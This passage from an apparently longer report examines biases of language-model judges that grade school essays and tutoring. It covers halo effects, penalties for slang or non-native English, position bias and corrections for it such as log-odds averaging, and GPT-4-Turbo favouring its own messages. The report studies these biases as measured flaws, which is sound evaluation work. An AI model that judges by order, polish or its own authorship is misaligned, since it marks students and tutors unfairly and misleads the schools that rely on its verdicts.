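The teachers and o1 also seem to have formed their overall ratings differently. Of the nine separate criteria, spelling and punctuation correlated least with the teachers' overall rating, at 0.61. For o1 the correlation was 0.89, and only expression and sentence structure had a stronger one. With only 20 stories, these correlations are rough, and they don't prove that spelling caused the higher ratings. GPT-4o's correlation for spelling was also 0.89, but nearly all its ratings moved together, which looks more like a halo effect than a particular emphasis on spelling. The ratings from o1 were more distinct from one another, so its correlation is better evidence of such an emphasis.

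One simple explanation for this is that good spelling and fluent sentences are easy to see in any text, whereas judging whether a plot works or an objection is fair takes a closer reading. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that models may also penalize slang because they have learned to associate informality with poor quality. Models learn mostly from formal writing, and the informal text they see comes disproportionately from places such as social media. Neither explanation has been tested on essays.

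### Which students gain and which lose?

A judge that bunches its scores toward the middle helps students with weak essays and harms those with strong ones, regardless of their writing style. A judge that prefers polished language helps fluent writers and harms students who write informally or are still learning English.

A student who argues very well in non-native English is therefore likely to lose the most, because both effects lower the mark. Both raise the mark of a fluent student with little to say. For a weak essay full of language errors, the two effects work against each other, so its mark could be close to a teacher's only because they cancel out. A school that checked only the average mark for second-language students could miss the problem, because the gains of the weakest might offset the losses of the best.

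Suppose Ines writes about the 7.10 bus in the slang she uses with her friends, and Callum has a chatbot turn "sleep is very important" into "adequate rest is fundamental to adolescent wellbeing". Her reasons are still better, and he still hasn't answered the parents who leave early for work. Their rubric has no criterion for language, so her 4 and his 3 should stand. The experiments with edited essays suggest that a model could lower her mark. They give less reason to expect it to raise his by much, since more complex wording added only about a tenth of a point in Walsh and Ivan's test.

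A penalty for slang or errors would be correct in a language exam, but a history or biology mark shouldn't depend on the quality of the English unless the rubric includes it. Switching to pairwise comparison would remove the bunching, because the judge no longer chooses a number, but a judge that prefers polished sentences can still prefer Callum's.

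## How much does the order of two essays matter, and can it be corrected?

The best evidence on how order affects judgments of school writing comes from No More Marking, which used the same stories by ten-year-olds as in its test of expert endorsements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 398 comparisons among 48 stories. Before each choice, it had to list the technical features of both stories and support each with a quotation. When the company swapped the order, 23% of the decisions changed, and the model tended to choose the second story.

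The company attributed all of these changes to the swap because the model ran at a temperature of 0. But even at that setting, a judge doesn't repeat every verdict. Earlier research cited in *Reliability without Validity* found a repeat rate above 95%, so noise probably explains only a few of the 23 points.

People show much less of this bias. In the company's database of 37,264,475 human decisions, judges chose the script on the left 19,003,267 times, or 51%. With so many decisions, this lean is certainly real, but it is tiny. The 51% is a net lean and is not directly comparable with the model's 23%, which counts every changed decision. A teacher who saw the same pairs twice would change some decisions too. If all of the model's changes favoured the second story, it chose that story 61.5% of the time over both orders (all of the 23% and half of the other 77%), so its net lean was at most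 11.5 points, against 1 point for people.

### Which judges lean, and which way?

Zheng and colleagues' *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), one of the earliest measurements, found that most judges favoured the first answer. Later models vary much more. In March and April 2026, the researchers behind *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges from nine companies on MT-Bench's chatbot conversations, showing each pair in both orders. They defined position bias as the distance from an even split:

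$$\text{position bias} = |P(\text{first answer wins}) - 0.5|$$

The table gives some of their results, with the share of choices that went to the favoured position.

| Judge | Position bias | Share for the favoured position |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 50.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 53.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 58.3% |
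| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 62.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 69.2% |

Small and cheap models tended to do worst, but a school can't reliably judge a model's bias by its age or maker. GPT-5.4 had almost twice the bias of GPT-4o (0.045), which is nearly two years older, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at opposite ends of the ranking. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers switched off the built-in reasoning of GPT-5.4 and several other recent models, so those models may behave differently in normal use.

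Qwen 3 8B, the most biased judge, was also the most repeatable, scoring 0.992 on a test–retest scale where 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988.

Other small models also do badly. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that swapping the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs made the verdicts inconsistent in 76% of cases for Llama 3 8B, 44% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

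A judge's order bias on one kind of text is a poor guide to its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a mild lean in the 21-judge study, but in *BayesJudge*, where the texts were summaries of news articles, it had the 794-to-1 lean described earlier towards the second text. The fitted order effect is equivalent to b = −4.7 in the d + b model, where d is the first text's lead in quality and b is the advantage of coming first. At that value, the second of two equally good summaries wins about 110 times for every win by the first.

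The direction of the bias can change even for a single model. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary in that study, by 273 pairs to 27, but it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions when Yagubyan had it compare chatbot answers.

A small test of student-style writing suggests milder effects. pairwiseLLM's *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing* describes a 2025 experiment with a software package for comparing pieces of writing. The 20 samples, each one to three sentences long, explain why writing is hard to assess. With one of the prompts, models picked the same winner in 82% to 94% of pairs when the order was swapped. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no clear preference for either position this time, choosing the first sample 52% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it. GPT-4o chose the second sample 58% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 chose the first 58% of the time.

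These samples range in steps from very weak to very strong, so many of the pairs are easy to judge, and order matters less when one text is clearly better. The prompt also warned the judge not to default to the first sample. In 11 of the 15 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the judge chose the second sample more often, so the warning may have made some models overcorrect.

The larger studies used general text, such as chatbot answers and news summaries, so No More Marking's 23% is still the most relevant figure for school essays. However, it covers only one model from October 2024 and one kind of writing.

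### Close pairs and longer lists

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 judges on chatbot answers and software-development tasks to find out when order matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 kept the same winner in 82% of the chatbot pairs after the answers were swapped. The smaller Claude 3 Haiku did so in 57% of the chatbot pairs and only 23% of the software pairs. Random inconsistency can't explain the 23%, because Claude 3 Haiku gave its most common answer about 90% of the time when the researchers repeated identical prompts.

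The bias depended little on the length of the answers and far more on the gap in quality. Judges were least consistent when the two models being compared were about equally good.

But part of that relationship results from how the quality gap was measured. Shi and colleagues inferred the gap from the judge's own win rates, counting each inconsistent pair as half a win for each side, so inconsistent verdicts pull the measured gap towards zero. If half the verdicts changed with the order, the better model's win rate could not exceed 75%, however much better it was.

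The 21-judge study offers a separate check, because one of its test sets, JudgeBench, contains difficult questions with objectively correct answers. A judge that can't identify the correct answer will find little difference between the two. Among the 16 judges that took both tests, the median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, it rose from 8% to 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench, which suggests that the flip rate depends on how hard the pair is for each judge.

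For schools, this means that order matters most when the essays are already hard to judge. Software that saves effort by mostly pairing essays of similar strength would therefore choose the pairs most affected by order.

Showing the judge three or more essays at once would take fewer model calls, but it gives the judge more positions to favour. Shi and colleagues gave four judges lists of three answers and moved each answer through every position. GPT-4o picked the same winner in all three arrangements 68% of the time, compared with 76% for both orders of a pair. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, consistency fell from 70% to 34%. Some drop is expected, and GPT-4o's is unremarkable, because a judge that guessed at random would be consistent half the time with pairs but only one time in nine with three answers.

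*Fragile Preferences* (2025) reports that models comparing three CVs or colours tended to favour the middle one. It also reports that models leaned towards the first option when all the options were good and towards later ones when they were worse. If essay judges do the same, the best essays in a year group would gain from coming first and the weakest from coming last.

Asking a model for a complete ranking in one step seems especially risky. Of the list methods tested in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), ranking the whole list directly showed the most position bias, and a method with an intermediate step before the final ranking showed the least.

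### The order of marks and criteria in a rubric

A judge that marks one essay at a time can still have a position bias, because the rubric lists the possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* rotated that order, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Google's Gemma 3 27B chose the last-listed score 31% of the time and the first-listed score 12% of the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b favored the first, choosing it 28% of the time and the last 17%. The larger gpt-oss-120b chose the positions almost equally often.

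A school would normally present the rubric's marks in the same order for every essay, perhaps from 1 to 6. A bias towards the last option would then raise marks across the class, much like leniency, and comparison with anchor essays would reveal it. This is less unfair than an order effect in pairwise comparison, which can treat two students in the same class differently. It could still change how students rank, because the bias may raise a borderline essay to the next mark without affecting a clear case.

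Many rubrics ask for several marks in one response, such as one for reasons and another for organisation. The order of these criteria also matters. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, it had a significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The gap between a criterion's scores in its best and worst positions averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and the texts, and was 0.8 at its largest. The Collective Intelligence Project found a similar effect in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, where the average score for clarity fell by about 3.5% when clarity was the last criterion.

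Scoring each criterion in a separate prompt would remove this order effect, but it can change the marks in another way. One of CIP's models gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when it scored only clarity, and 4 when it scored other criteria at the same time. A school that switches to separate prompts would need to recalibrate its marks.

The usual way to correct for the order of score options is to run the judge with several orderings and average the marks. Randomly chosen orderings worked about as well as balanced ones. Three balanced orderings gave 70% of the improvement in correlation with human scores that ten gave, and five gave 87%. Running the same ordering ten times gave only 8% of that improvement.

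The improvement was clear in only 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mostly for judges with a strong bias. Some of it probably has nothing to do with bias, because the average of a 3, a 4 and a 4 separates essays more finely than a single 4 does. Repeating one ordering at a temperature of 0 rarely produces such different scores.

### Why would order matter at all?

No More Marking observed that nobody had been able to find out why models prefer one position, but researchers have ruled out some simple explanations. Shi and colleagues' repeated trials show that the bias isn't just noise, and their regressions show that length plays only a minor role. When models chose from a list of scores, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 left the position bias about the same. Rewriting the list as ordinary prose made the bias 21% stronger, so the list layout isn't the cause.

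Reasoning has mixed effects on position bias. Asking gpt-oss-20b for more reasoning reduced its bias towards certain score positions at first, then increased it slightly. In pairwiseLLM's test, reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's consistency from 90% to 93% but lowered GPT-5.1's from 93% to 86%. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that leaving out the written reasoning reduced cases of extreme position bias in pairwise judging.

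A more promising explanation is that most language models use causal attention, so the model's representation of each word can draw on earlier words but not on later ones. If Callum's essay comes second, the model can take Ines's into account when it processes his, but it has no information about his when it processes hers, whereas a teacher can look back and forth between the two.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Shi and colleagues describe methods that change either causal attention or the way the model represents word positions, and they credit these methods with eliminating position bias. If removing the asymmetry removes the bias, the asymmetry is probably part of the cause. But it doesn't explain why one model prefers the first text and another the second, or why GPT-4o-mini seems to switch between tasks. The direction of the bias may come from patterns in each model's training,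 but these studies did not test that.

### Correcting the verdict on one pair

Suppose that, to a certain judge, Ines's essay is better than Callum's by d = 0.5, and that the judge favours the second position, with b = −0.8. The d + b model gives her these chances of winning:

$$P(\text{Ines wins when first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.5 - 0.8)}} \approx 0.43$$

$$P(\text{Ines wins when second}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.5 + 0.8)}} \approx 0.79$$

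Without an order effect, her chance would be 0.62. So the better essay usually loses when it comes first and wins too easily when it comes second. The main corrections have different effects on this pair:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Always show Ines first | Ines wins 43% of the time |
| Choose the order at random, judge once | Ines wins 61% of the time |
| Judge both orders, call disagreements ties | Ines wins 33%, Callum wins 12%, about 54% are ties |
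| Average the two probabilities | 0.61 for Ines |
| Average the two log-odds | d = 0.5, or 0.62 for Ines |

Choosing the order at random takes no extra work and gives neither student an advantage in advance, but the result of this comparison still depends heavily on which order is chosen.

Judging both orders and calling disagreements ties is more cautious. If the noise in the two runs is independent, more than half the results are ties. Most of these ties come from noise rather than the order effect, since an equally noisy judge with no order effect would still give conflicting verdicts 47% of the time on a pair this close. Counting a tie as half a win for each student gives Ines 61%, exactly the same as averaging the two probabilities.

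Throwing the ties away cancels the order effect but makes the quality gap look twice as large as it is. Ines wins 73% of the remaining comparisons, as expected with a gap of 1.0. Fitting a scale to the decided pairs alone would therefore exaggerate the differences between students.

Averaging log-odds avoids both problems. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). For Ines they are −0.3 when she comes first and 1.3 when she comes second, and

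$$\frac{(d + b) + (d - b)}{2} = \frac{-0.3 + 1.3}{2} = 0.5 = d$$

The order effect has opposite signs in the two orders, so it cancels completely when they are combined. *BayesJudge* proves the same result for a model that also allows ties.

Averaging plain probabilities comes close in this example only because the order effect is moderate. With b = −4.7, the value for Claude Haiku 4.5 on news summaries, Ines would win about 1.5% of the time when first and 99.5% when second. These average to 50.5%, which almost erases her advantage. Averaging the log-odds would still recover her advantage of 0.5 in theory, but the school would need hundreds of runs in each order, for a single pair, to distinguish Ines's 1.5% chance of winning when first from Callum's 0.5% chance when he is first.

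Log-odds also require probabilities, but a judge normally returns only a choice. Some models can return the probability of each possible answer, though according to the 21-judge study, most of the providers it used don't offer this. A school can instead estimate the probabilities by running the judge repeatedly at a higher temperature. At a temperature of 0, nearly every run gives the same answer, and log-odds are infinite when one essay wins every time.

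### Correcting a whole scale

Schools usually need a ranking of many essays rather than a precise verdict on one pair. Random order helps more across many comparisons, because each essay sometimes comes first and sometimes second, but some essays will still land in one position more often by chance. If each essay takes part in 20 comparisons, about one in nine will occupy the same position at least 14 times. With b = −0.8, an essay that comes first 14 times and second 6 times loses roughly 0.3 on the strength scale, more than half the gap between Ines and Callum. Software can avoid this by putting every essay first ten times and second ten times.

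The Bradley–Terry model can also include a term for the order effect, estimated together with the strength of every essay. A win in the favoured position then counts for less than a win in the other. A school doesn't need to run every pair in both orders, as long as the positions vary enough, so it can use the saved calls to compare new pairs. *BayesJudge* tests the value of such a term on news summaries. Removing it reduced the average probability that the model gave to the verdicts on a new pair by about 12%, a modest loss that still shows the term captured a real effect.

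An ordinary order term assumes that b is about the same for every pair, which *Fragile Preferences* gives reason to doubt. If coming first helps by 0.8 among strong essays and hurts by 0.8 among weak ones, a single estimate could be close to zero and would correct neither group. Judging each pair in both orders is safer because that pair's b cancels out. The model could also let b vary with the average strength of the two essays.

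A sensible compromise for a large assessment is to balance the positions, include an order term and judge a sample of pairs in both orders. The sample should contain strong, average and weak essays. If the order effect differs between these groups, the school needs the more flexible model or more swapped pairs.

### Changing the judge instead

The easiest correction, asking the judge to be fair, seems to do little. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, an instruction to ignore the order of the score options left the bias at 99% of its original strength. Step-by-step checking reduced it to 92%. Two worked examples, one from each end of the scale, reduced it to 66%, the largest reduction from any change to the prompt.

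*Split and Merge* (2024) divides both answers into segments and puts the matching parts next to each other, so that neither answer comes entirely first. This raised GPT-4's consistency to as much as 98% and made GPT-3.5's agreement with humans comparable to GPT-4's. Those results are impressive for chatbot answers, but essay rubrics often reward structure. A judge that reads one student's opening, then the other's, then each student's objection in turn may find it harder to see whether either argument holds together.

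Developers can also train a judge to ignore order by showing it each pair in both orders and rewarding it only when it picks the same text each time. Training a model to be a judge isn't enough on its own. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports that when the researchers swapped the positions of two answers, its specially trained judges still preferred whichever came first.

The training needs correct verdicts as well as consistent ones, because a judge that always picked the longer essay would give the same verdict in either order. Most schools can't train a judge, and they can't alter causal attention in a commercial model because that requires access to the model's internal workings. They will usually have to rely on swapping, balancing and statistics instead.

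### Does this solve the problem?

No More Marking listed three possible fixes: making multiple comparisons, reversing the order and allowing ties, and keeping humans involved. It concluded that none of these seemed to address the issue. Shi and colleagues similarly say that treating inconsistent verdicts as ties is useful in practice but doesn't reduce the bias itself.

Balancing positions and including an order term can remove most of the advantage that some students gain in the ranking because their essays come second. The judge itself remains just as sensitive to order as before, and the correction can't supply a good reason for a preference that had none.

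No More Marking now relies on AI judges anyway. Its *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* reports that all the big disagreements between models and people so far were due to human error, mostly handwriting bias. This is reassuring about gross mistakes, but even high agreement with people is weak evidence that order doesn't affect a judge. Suppose a judge's choice depended entirely on order in 23% of pairs and matched the human choice in the rest. If the order were random, the judge would still agree with people 88.5% of the time.

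Swapping the order leaves close pairs undecided. If the two verdicts disagree, the school can accept a tie, run the judge more times or ask a teacher. In No More Marking's test, the verdicts disagreed in 23% of 398 comparisons, or about 92 pairs. No More Marking reports that its teachers take 27 to 34 seconds per decision, so one teacher could settle these pairs in 41 to 52 minutes. Teachers would also disagree about many of them, but they wouldn't share the model's strong position bias. Their time is best spent on essays near a grade boundary, because a tie between two essays well above it does no harm.

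Swapping the order also doesn't correct a bias that moves with the text. Suppose Callum adds his invented Harvard study, and it raises the judge's preference for his essay by 1.5 on the same scale. Ines's lead of 0.5 becomes a deficit of 1.0. Averaging the log-odds over both orders gives exactly −1.0, which accurately measures the judge's preference but doesn't correct the mistake in it.

The correction can even hide this mistake. If a judge has no random variation and an order effect of −0.8, the original gap of 0.5 is small enough that swapping the essays changes the verdict. A school that sends such disagreements to a teacher would have had the pair checked. With the fake study, the gap is larger than the order effect, so Callum wins in both orders and the school doesn't send the pair to the teacher.

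## Do the same biases appear when models judge tutoring?

Swapping the order of two tutoring texts changes many verdicts, much as it does with essays. Length and fluent, model-like writing also seem to influence verdicts, but almost no studies have tested the effects of citations and formatting on models that judge tutoring.

### Why tutoring is harder to judge than an essay

Unlike a finished essay, a tutor's reply is part of a conversation, and its value depends on what the student learns from it, which the transcript may not show. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a language model plays the student. The problem is to find how long Jeff runs in a week if he usually runs an hour a day from Monday to Friday, but this week runs 20 minutes less on Thursday and 10 minutes more on Friday. With the tutor's help, the student correctly works out a total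 of 290 minutes, and a judge that read only the tutoring would see a success. The student then gets a similar new problem wrong. All five AI tutors in the study failed on this case, whichever of five teaching strategies they used.

Judges often see only part of a conversation. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut every conversation to five turns because people took much longer to compare whole ones. Their annotators rated an AI tutor as more concise than human tutors, although its full conversations had more turns in 135 of 210 cases and fewer in 68. The annotators were following instructions to look for progress within the excerpt, but an excerpt can't show how long a tutor takes to finish or how the conversation ends. In a side test with GPT-4o as the tutor, 2 of 30 conversations ended with a message containing nonsense.

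Good tutoring can also mean saying less. *ExplainRoute* (Gai, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a programming tutor that withholds answers. The tutor reads a line of code and a student's explanation of it, then asks the student either to explain the line again or to answer one question about the missing idea. Gai and colleagues cite research in which students who produced their own explanations understood more than those who only studied the material. An immediate answer also hides what the student had misunderstood. A short question can therefore teach better than a complete, well-organised explanation, which a judge of general chatbot answers would usually reward.

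### Order, length and self-preference in study advice

*Towards Reliable Generative AI-Driven Scaffolding* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested model judges on short messages of study advice for pupils writing an essay, rather than on full dialogues. The 66 Australian pupils, aged 12 to 15, had 45 minutes to read about AI in medicine and write 200 to 300 words. Software recorded what they did, such as checking the timer or rereading the task. GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Gemini-Pro each used these records to write every pupil a 100-word message at three points in the task. The same three models, all from late 2023, then judged 594 pairs of these messages, each in both orders.

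| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first position | Favoured the second position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 77.3% | 10.9% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 71.2% | 20.4% | 8.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.5% | 21.7% | 7.7% |

The flip rates are fairly similar, from 23% to 30%, but the directions differ. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the first position in about 129 pairs and the second in 46. If the order effect were the same for every pair, this judge would pick the first of two equally good messages about 63% of the time. Gemini-Pro's flips split into about 65 and 70 pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

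Gemini-Pro was therefore inconsistent but didn't strongly favour either position. Its flips may be noise, or the order may have biased it towards the first message in some pairs and the second in others. Running each prompt again in the same order would help to distinguish the two. Either way, the lack of a strong overall preference doesn't make a single verdict reliable, since swapping the messages changed the winner in nearly a quarter of the pairs.

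Qian and colleagues also tested whether one verdict influences the next, as in the contrast effect in human marking. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts had a weak association with its verdicts in the previous request (0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1). Separate requests normally share no memory, so the previous pair probably did not cause the association. If the software sent similar pairs one after another, neighbouring verdicts would resemble each other.

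When only one of the two messages exceeded the word limit, all three judges tended to prefer it, even after the analysis controlled for which models had written the messages and the order in which they appeared. The estimated effect in log-odds was 0.86 for Gemini-Pro and 0.80 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 0.19 for GPT-4-Turbo. A judge had some reason to count the extra length as a fault, because it broke an instruction to the writer. However, a longer message may also contain more useful advice, and the analysis did not control for the quality of individual messages.

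GPT-4-Turbo's weakness was that it favored its own messages. It chose them over each rival's about 76% of the time, roughly 25 percentage points more often than the other judges did. The other two judges showed little self-preference, with an average gap of 2 points.

Some of GPT-4-Turbo's preference may be deserved. Human experts checked 144 messages from each model for clear breaches of the writing instructions. They found 29 faulty messages from GPT-3.5 Turbo, 19 from Gemini-Pro and none from GPT-4-Turbo. When the judges compared a faulty message with a sound one, GPT-4-Turbo chose the sound one 70% of the time, while the other two did no better than chance.

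Self-preference could produce almost the same figure as that 70%, even without good judgement. GPT-4-Turbo had written the sound message in 48 of the 80 pairs. Suppose a judge detected no faults, picked GPT-4-Turbo's messages 76% of the time because it preferred their style, and guessed in the other 32 pairs. It would still be right about 66% of the time, within the margin of error of the actual result. Testing GPT-4-Turbo only on pairs written by the other two models would remove this problem.

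### Do judges prefer AI tutors to human ones?

Pal Chowdhury and colleagues compared human tutors with an AI tutor on 210 school maths problems. The human tutors had teaching experience and typed messages to a student played by a language model. The AI tutor used GPT-4, with extra software to stop it from giving false feedback, and taught the same simulated student. The researchers then recruited 35 other people who reported teaching experience, and five of them compared each pair of excerpts. The researchers did not tell them that any of the tutors or students were AI.

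GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B judged the same excerpts in both orders. They could declare a tie but never did, so the researchers counted a pair as a tie whenever swapping the order changed the verdict. This happened in 12% to 25% of pairs, depending on the judge and the quality it was rating. The study doesn't report whether the flips favored the first or second excerpt, so they could be noise, position bias or both.

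The table shows the AI tutor's share of the verdicts, counting each tie as half a win. Scaffolding means helping students do the next step themselves instead of doing it for them.

| Quality | Human annotators | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 56% | 69% |
| Engagement | 52% | 74% |
| Empathy | 57% | 82% |
| Scaffolding | 55% | 83% |

People also preferred the AI tutor, although their preference on engagement was too small to be statistically significant. The models preferred it by far larger margins.

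Noise in the human verdicts could explain part of this gap. The annotators often disagreed with one another, with chance-corrected agreement of only 0.11 to 0.25, and random disagreement pulls an average towards 50%. A more consistent judge with the same preferences would therefore favour the AI tutor more often. But that judge's scores would also correlate with the human scores across pairs, and the models' scores hardly did. Allowing for noise in both sets of scores, shared preferences should have produced a correlation of roughly 0.6 or 0.7, so the models probably valued different things from the annotators.

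Pal Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that LLM judges favour text written by LLMs. A general preference for model-written text would fit the results better than a preference for the judge's own model family, which can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o is related to the model behind the AI tutor, but it chose that tutor in both orders 69% of the time, compared with 73% for Qwen and 64% for Llama.

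A preference for correct typing would also lower the human tutors' scores. They had no spellchecker, and their messages contained typos, missing capitals and grammatical errors. Models that mark down informal or faulty English in essays might also mark it down in tutoring. The human annotators saw the same errors but may have penalized them less.

The AI tutor may also have taught better. In 45 of the conversations, the human tutors sent a total of 40 messages that told the student part of the solution, while the AI tutor sent none. The human tutors knew their student was a machine, which may have reduced their effort.

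Two edits to the human tutors' messages could help separate these explanations. The researchers could first correct the spelling and punctuation and run the judges again. If the AI tutor's lead shrank, typing errors were part of the cause. The researchers could then ask a model to reword the messages while keeping every hint and question. A further drop would suggest that the judges prefer model-like wording, and any remaining lead would more likely reflect the teaching.

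When GPT-4o compared the tutors on "human likeness", it chose the AI tutor in both orders for 137 pairs and the human tutor in both orders for only 26. A fluent message can sound more natural than a badly typed one, but GPT-4o's general preference for the AI tutor may also have affected this rating, which would be a halo effect. The human annotators showed a similar pattern. One person's ratings of the four qualities agreed more closely than different people's ratings of the same quality.

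### Surface signs of good teaching

Good tutors ask questions, so a judge may learn to treat a question as a sign of good tutoring, much as it may treat references as a sign of a careful essay. A tutor can then earn credit for a question that leaves the student nothing to think about.

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI tutors teach students from different backgrounds equally well. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b judges each tutor message on several yes-or-no points, including whether the message guides the student with a specific question and whether it leaves the student something to work out.

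In the example, a student has to name the state of matter with properties between those of a liquid and a gas, and eventually guesses "supercritical". The tutor confirms that it is a supercritical fluid, asks why it has that name, and adds in the same message that the name has to do with passing a critical point. The judge gave credit for a guiding question and for leaving the student a task. The human annotators gave credit for neither, because the tutor had already answered the question. The judge's rubric explicitly excluded questions that the tutor answers in the same message.

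Zhao and colleagues think the judge reacted to the question mark and the words "Can you recall". That is plausible, but they infer it from one conversation. Deleting the sentence that gives the reason would test it, because the question would then be a real one. An accurate judge should change its rating from no to yes, while a judge that only detects questions would rate both versions yes.

Such errors don't seem to dominate. Three people labelled 180 tutor messages from 18 conversations, and the judge's chance-corrected agreement with them was 0.79 on both of these points. The people's agreement with one another was 0.81. The judge's agreement with them was higher for recognising the student's mistake (0.94) and for correcting it in a gentle tone (1.00).

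Zhao and colleagues argue that the undeserved credit doesn't distort their comparisons between groups of students, because it raises every group's scores. Their argument holds if the tutor answers its own questions equally often with each group. In a ranking of tutors, though, one that often answers its own questions would gain an advantage over one that waits for the student.

*ExplainRoute* provides some evidence that judges consider more than whether a reply contains a question. Gai and colleagues tested four versions of their tutor that had to ask the student something and could not fill in an answer. One version couldn't see the student's explanation, so it could ask only a general question about the code. An LLM judge gave its replies an average of 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.5 to 4.7 for the other three, which could see the explanation.

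However, the judge also knew which version had produced each reply, and this may have influenced its scores. Teaching assistants who did not know the version also preferred the better-informed replies in a sample of 40 cases, so the difference in quality is probably real, although the judge may have exaggerated it.

Software can also rely on surface signs. The program that checked the tutor's replies rejected any reply from these versions that had text in the answer field. It did not check whether the question itself gave the answer away, so Gai and colleagues had to assess that separately.

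### What high agreement with people can hide

The judges in *MisconceptDialogue* also agreed closely with people, but their task was different. Lee and colleagues gave a simulated student a mathematical misconception and had an AI tutor try to correct it. The student then attempted a new problem, and the judge decided whether the answer showed correct understanding. On 200 of these dialogues, four LLM judges agreed with the majority verdict of three people at a kappa of 0.74 to 0.91.

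The three people had an average kappa of only 0.51 to 0.55 with one another. A majority verdict is less noisy than one person's verdict, so a judge that shares the common view can match the majority better than two individuals match each other. The lower agreement among people therefore doesn't mean that the models understood the students better.

These judges also had an easier question. They saw the correct solution and decided whether a student had understood a piece of maths, which is closer to marking a short answer than to judging teaching. Their verdicts matched the human majority in 90% to 98% of cases. Naeem and colleagues found much lower agreement when judges rated the tutor's reply itself. GPT-5 gave the same label as the human annotators 66% of the time, and the open judge Prometheus 2 did so 47% of the time. Some of this gap arises because the judges in that study had three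 labels to choose from instead of two.

A small model that Naeem and colleagues had trained on human labels did better, at 72%. When it was wrong, it tended to be too generous, answering "yes" where people had answered "to some extent" or "no". The judge in *EduFair-Bench* was also too generous in the paper's worked example.

Judges from different model families can disagree widely even on the easier question. In another part of their study, Lee and colleagues had six models judge how often students had understood. The average pass rate for one set of dialogues ranged from 21% with Mistral 7B to 50% with Qwen3.5 9B, and was 26% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

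Lee and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to a mismatch in the background information the judges received. When GPT-5.4 judged a different set of 2,250 dialogues with the right information, it passed 78.5% of the students, close to GPT-5-mini's 81.3%. Because the dialogues were different, the correction may not explain the whole rise from 26%. Still, a school that compares judges should first check that each receives the same problem, solution and conversation.

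A judge of student understanding can also miss differences in the teaching. Lee and colleagues gave some tutors the student's actual misconception and others a wrong one. GPT-5-mini, the judge, found that 76.6% of students succeeded when the tutor had the right diagnosis and 80.8% when it had the wrong one. That difference could be due to chance. The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, the simulated students may have recovered anyway, or the judge may have been unable to tell the difference. The judge agreed closely with people about student understanding, but that doesn't show which of these happened.

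### The missing test of citations and formatting

None of these studies reports a test that adds a citation, a textbook reference, mathematical typesetting or a list to a tutor's reply without changing anything else. Zhao and colleagues told their tutors not to use lists, and Qian and colleagues asked for messages in paragraph form. Lee and colleagues note that little research has examined how authority bias and similar biases affect the judging of tutoring.

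A first test could use the child who adds ½ and ¼ and gets 2/6. A plain reply might be, "You added the tops and the bottoms of ½ and ¼. How many quarters make a half?" A researcher could edit this reply in several ways and ask the judge to rate each version on MRBench's four points, which are whether it notices the mistake, locates it, gives guidance and offers a next step.

| Edit | Fair effect on the ratings |
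|---|---|
| Add a neutral sentence | None |
| Say that an invented teaching handbook recommends this question | None |
| Name a page in the child's own textbook that shows halves and quarters | Guidance or the next step may improve |
| Turn the two sentences into a bulleted list | None |
| Write the fractions in LaTeX, a code for typesetting maths | None if the child sees normal fractions, a fall if the child sees the code |
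| Add "Two" after the question | Guidance and the next step should get worse |

In the LaTeX version, the judge may read the code while the child sees neat fractions on a screen. A judge that penalised the code would then be marking something the child never saw. If the tutoring software can't display LaTeX, the child sees the code too and the penalty is fair.

Adding "Two" checks whether the judge notices when the tutor does the child's work. The researcher could then add a handbook reference and a tidy list to this worse reply, and have the judge compare it with the plain question in both orders. If the judge preferred the plain question before these additions but not after them, the reference and list had outweighed the quality of the teaching.

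The plain reply may already deserve a "yes" on all four points, in which case adding a reference could not raise its ratings. The test therefore also needs a weaker reply, such as "Not quite. Have another look at the bottom numbers." It should use many dialogues and students of different ages, and experienced teachers should rate the same versions, as in the essay audit.

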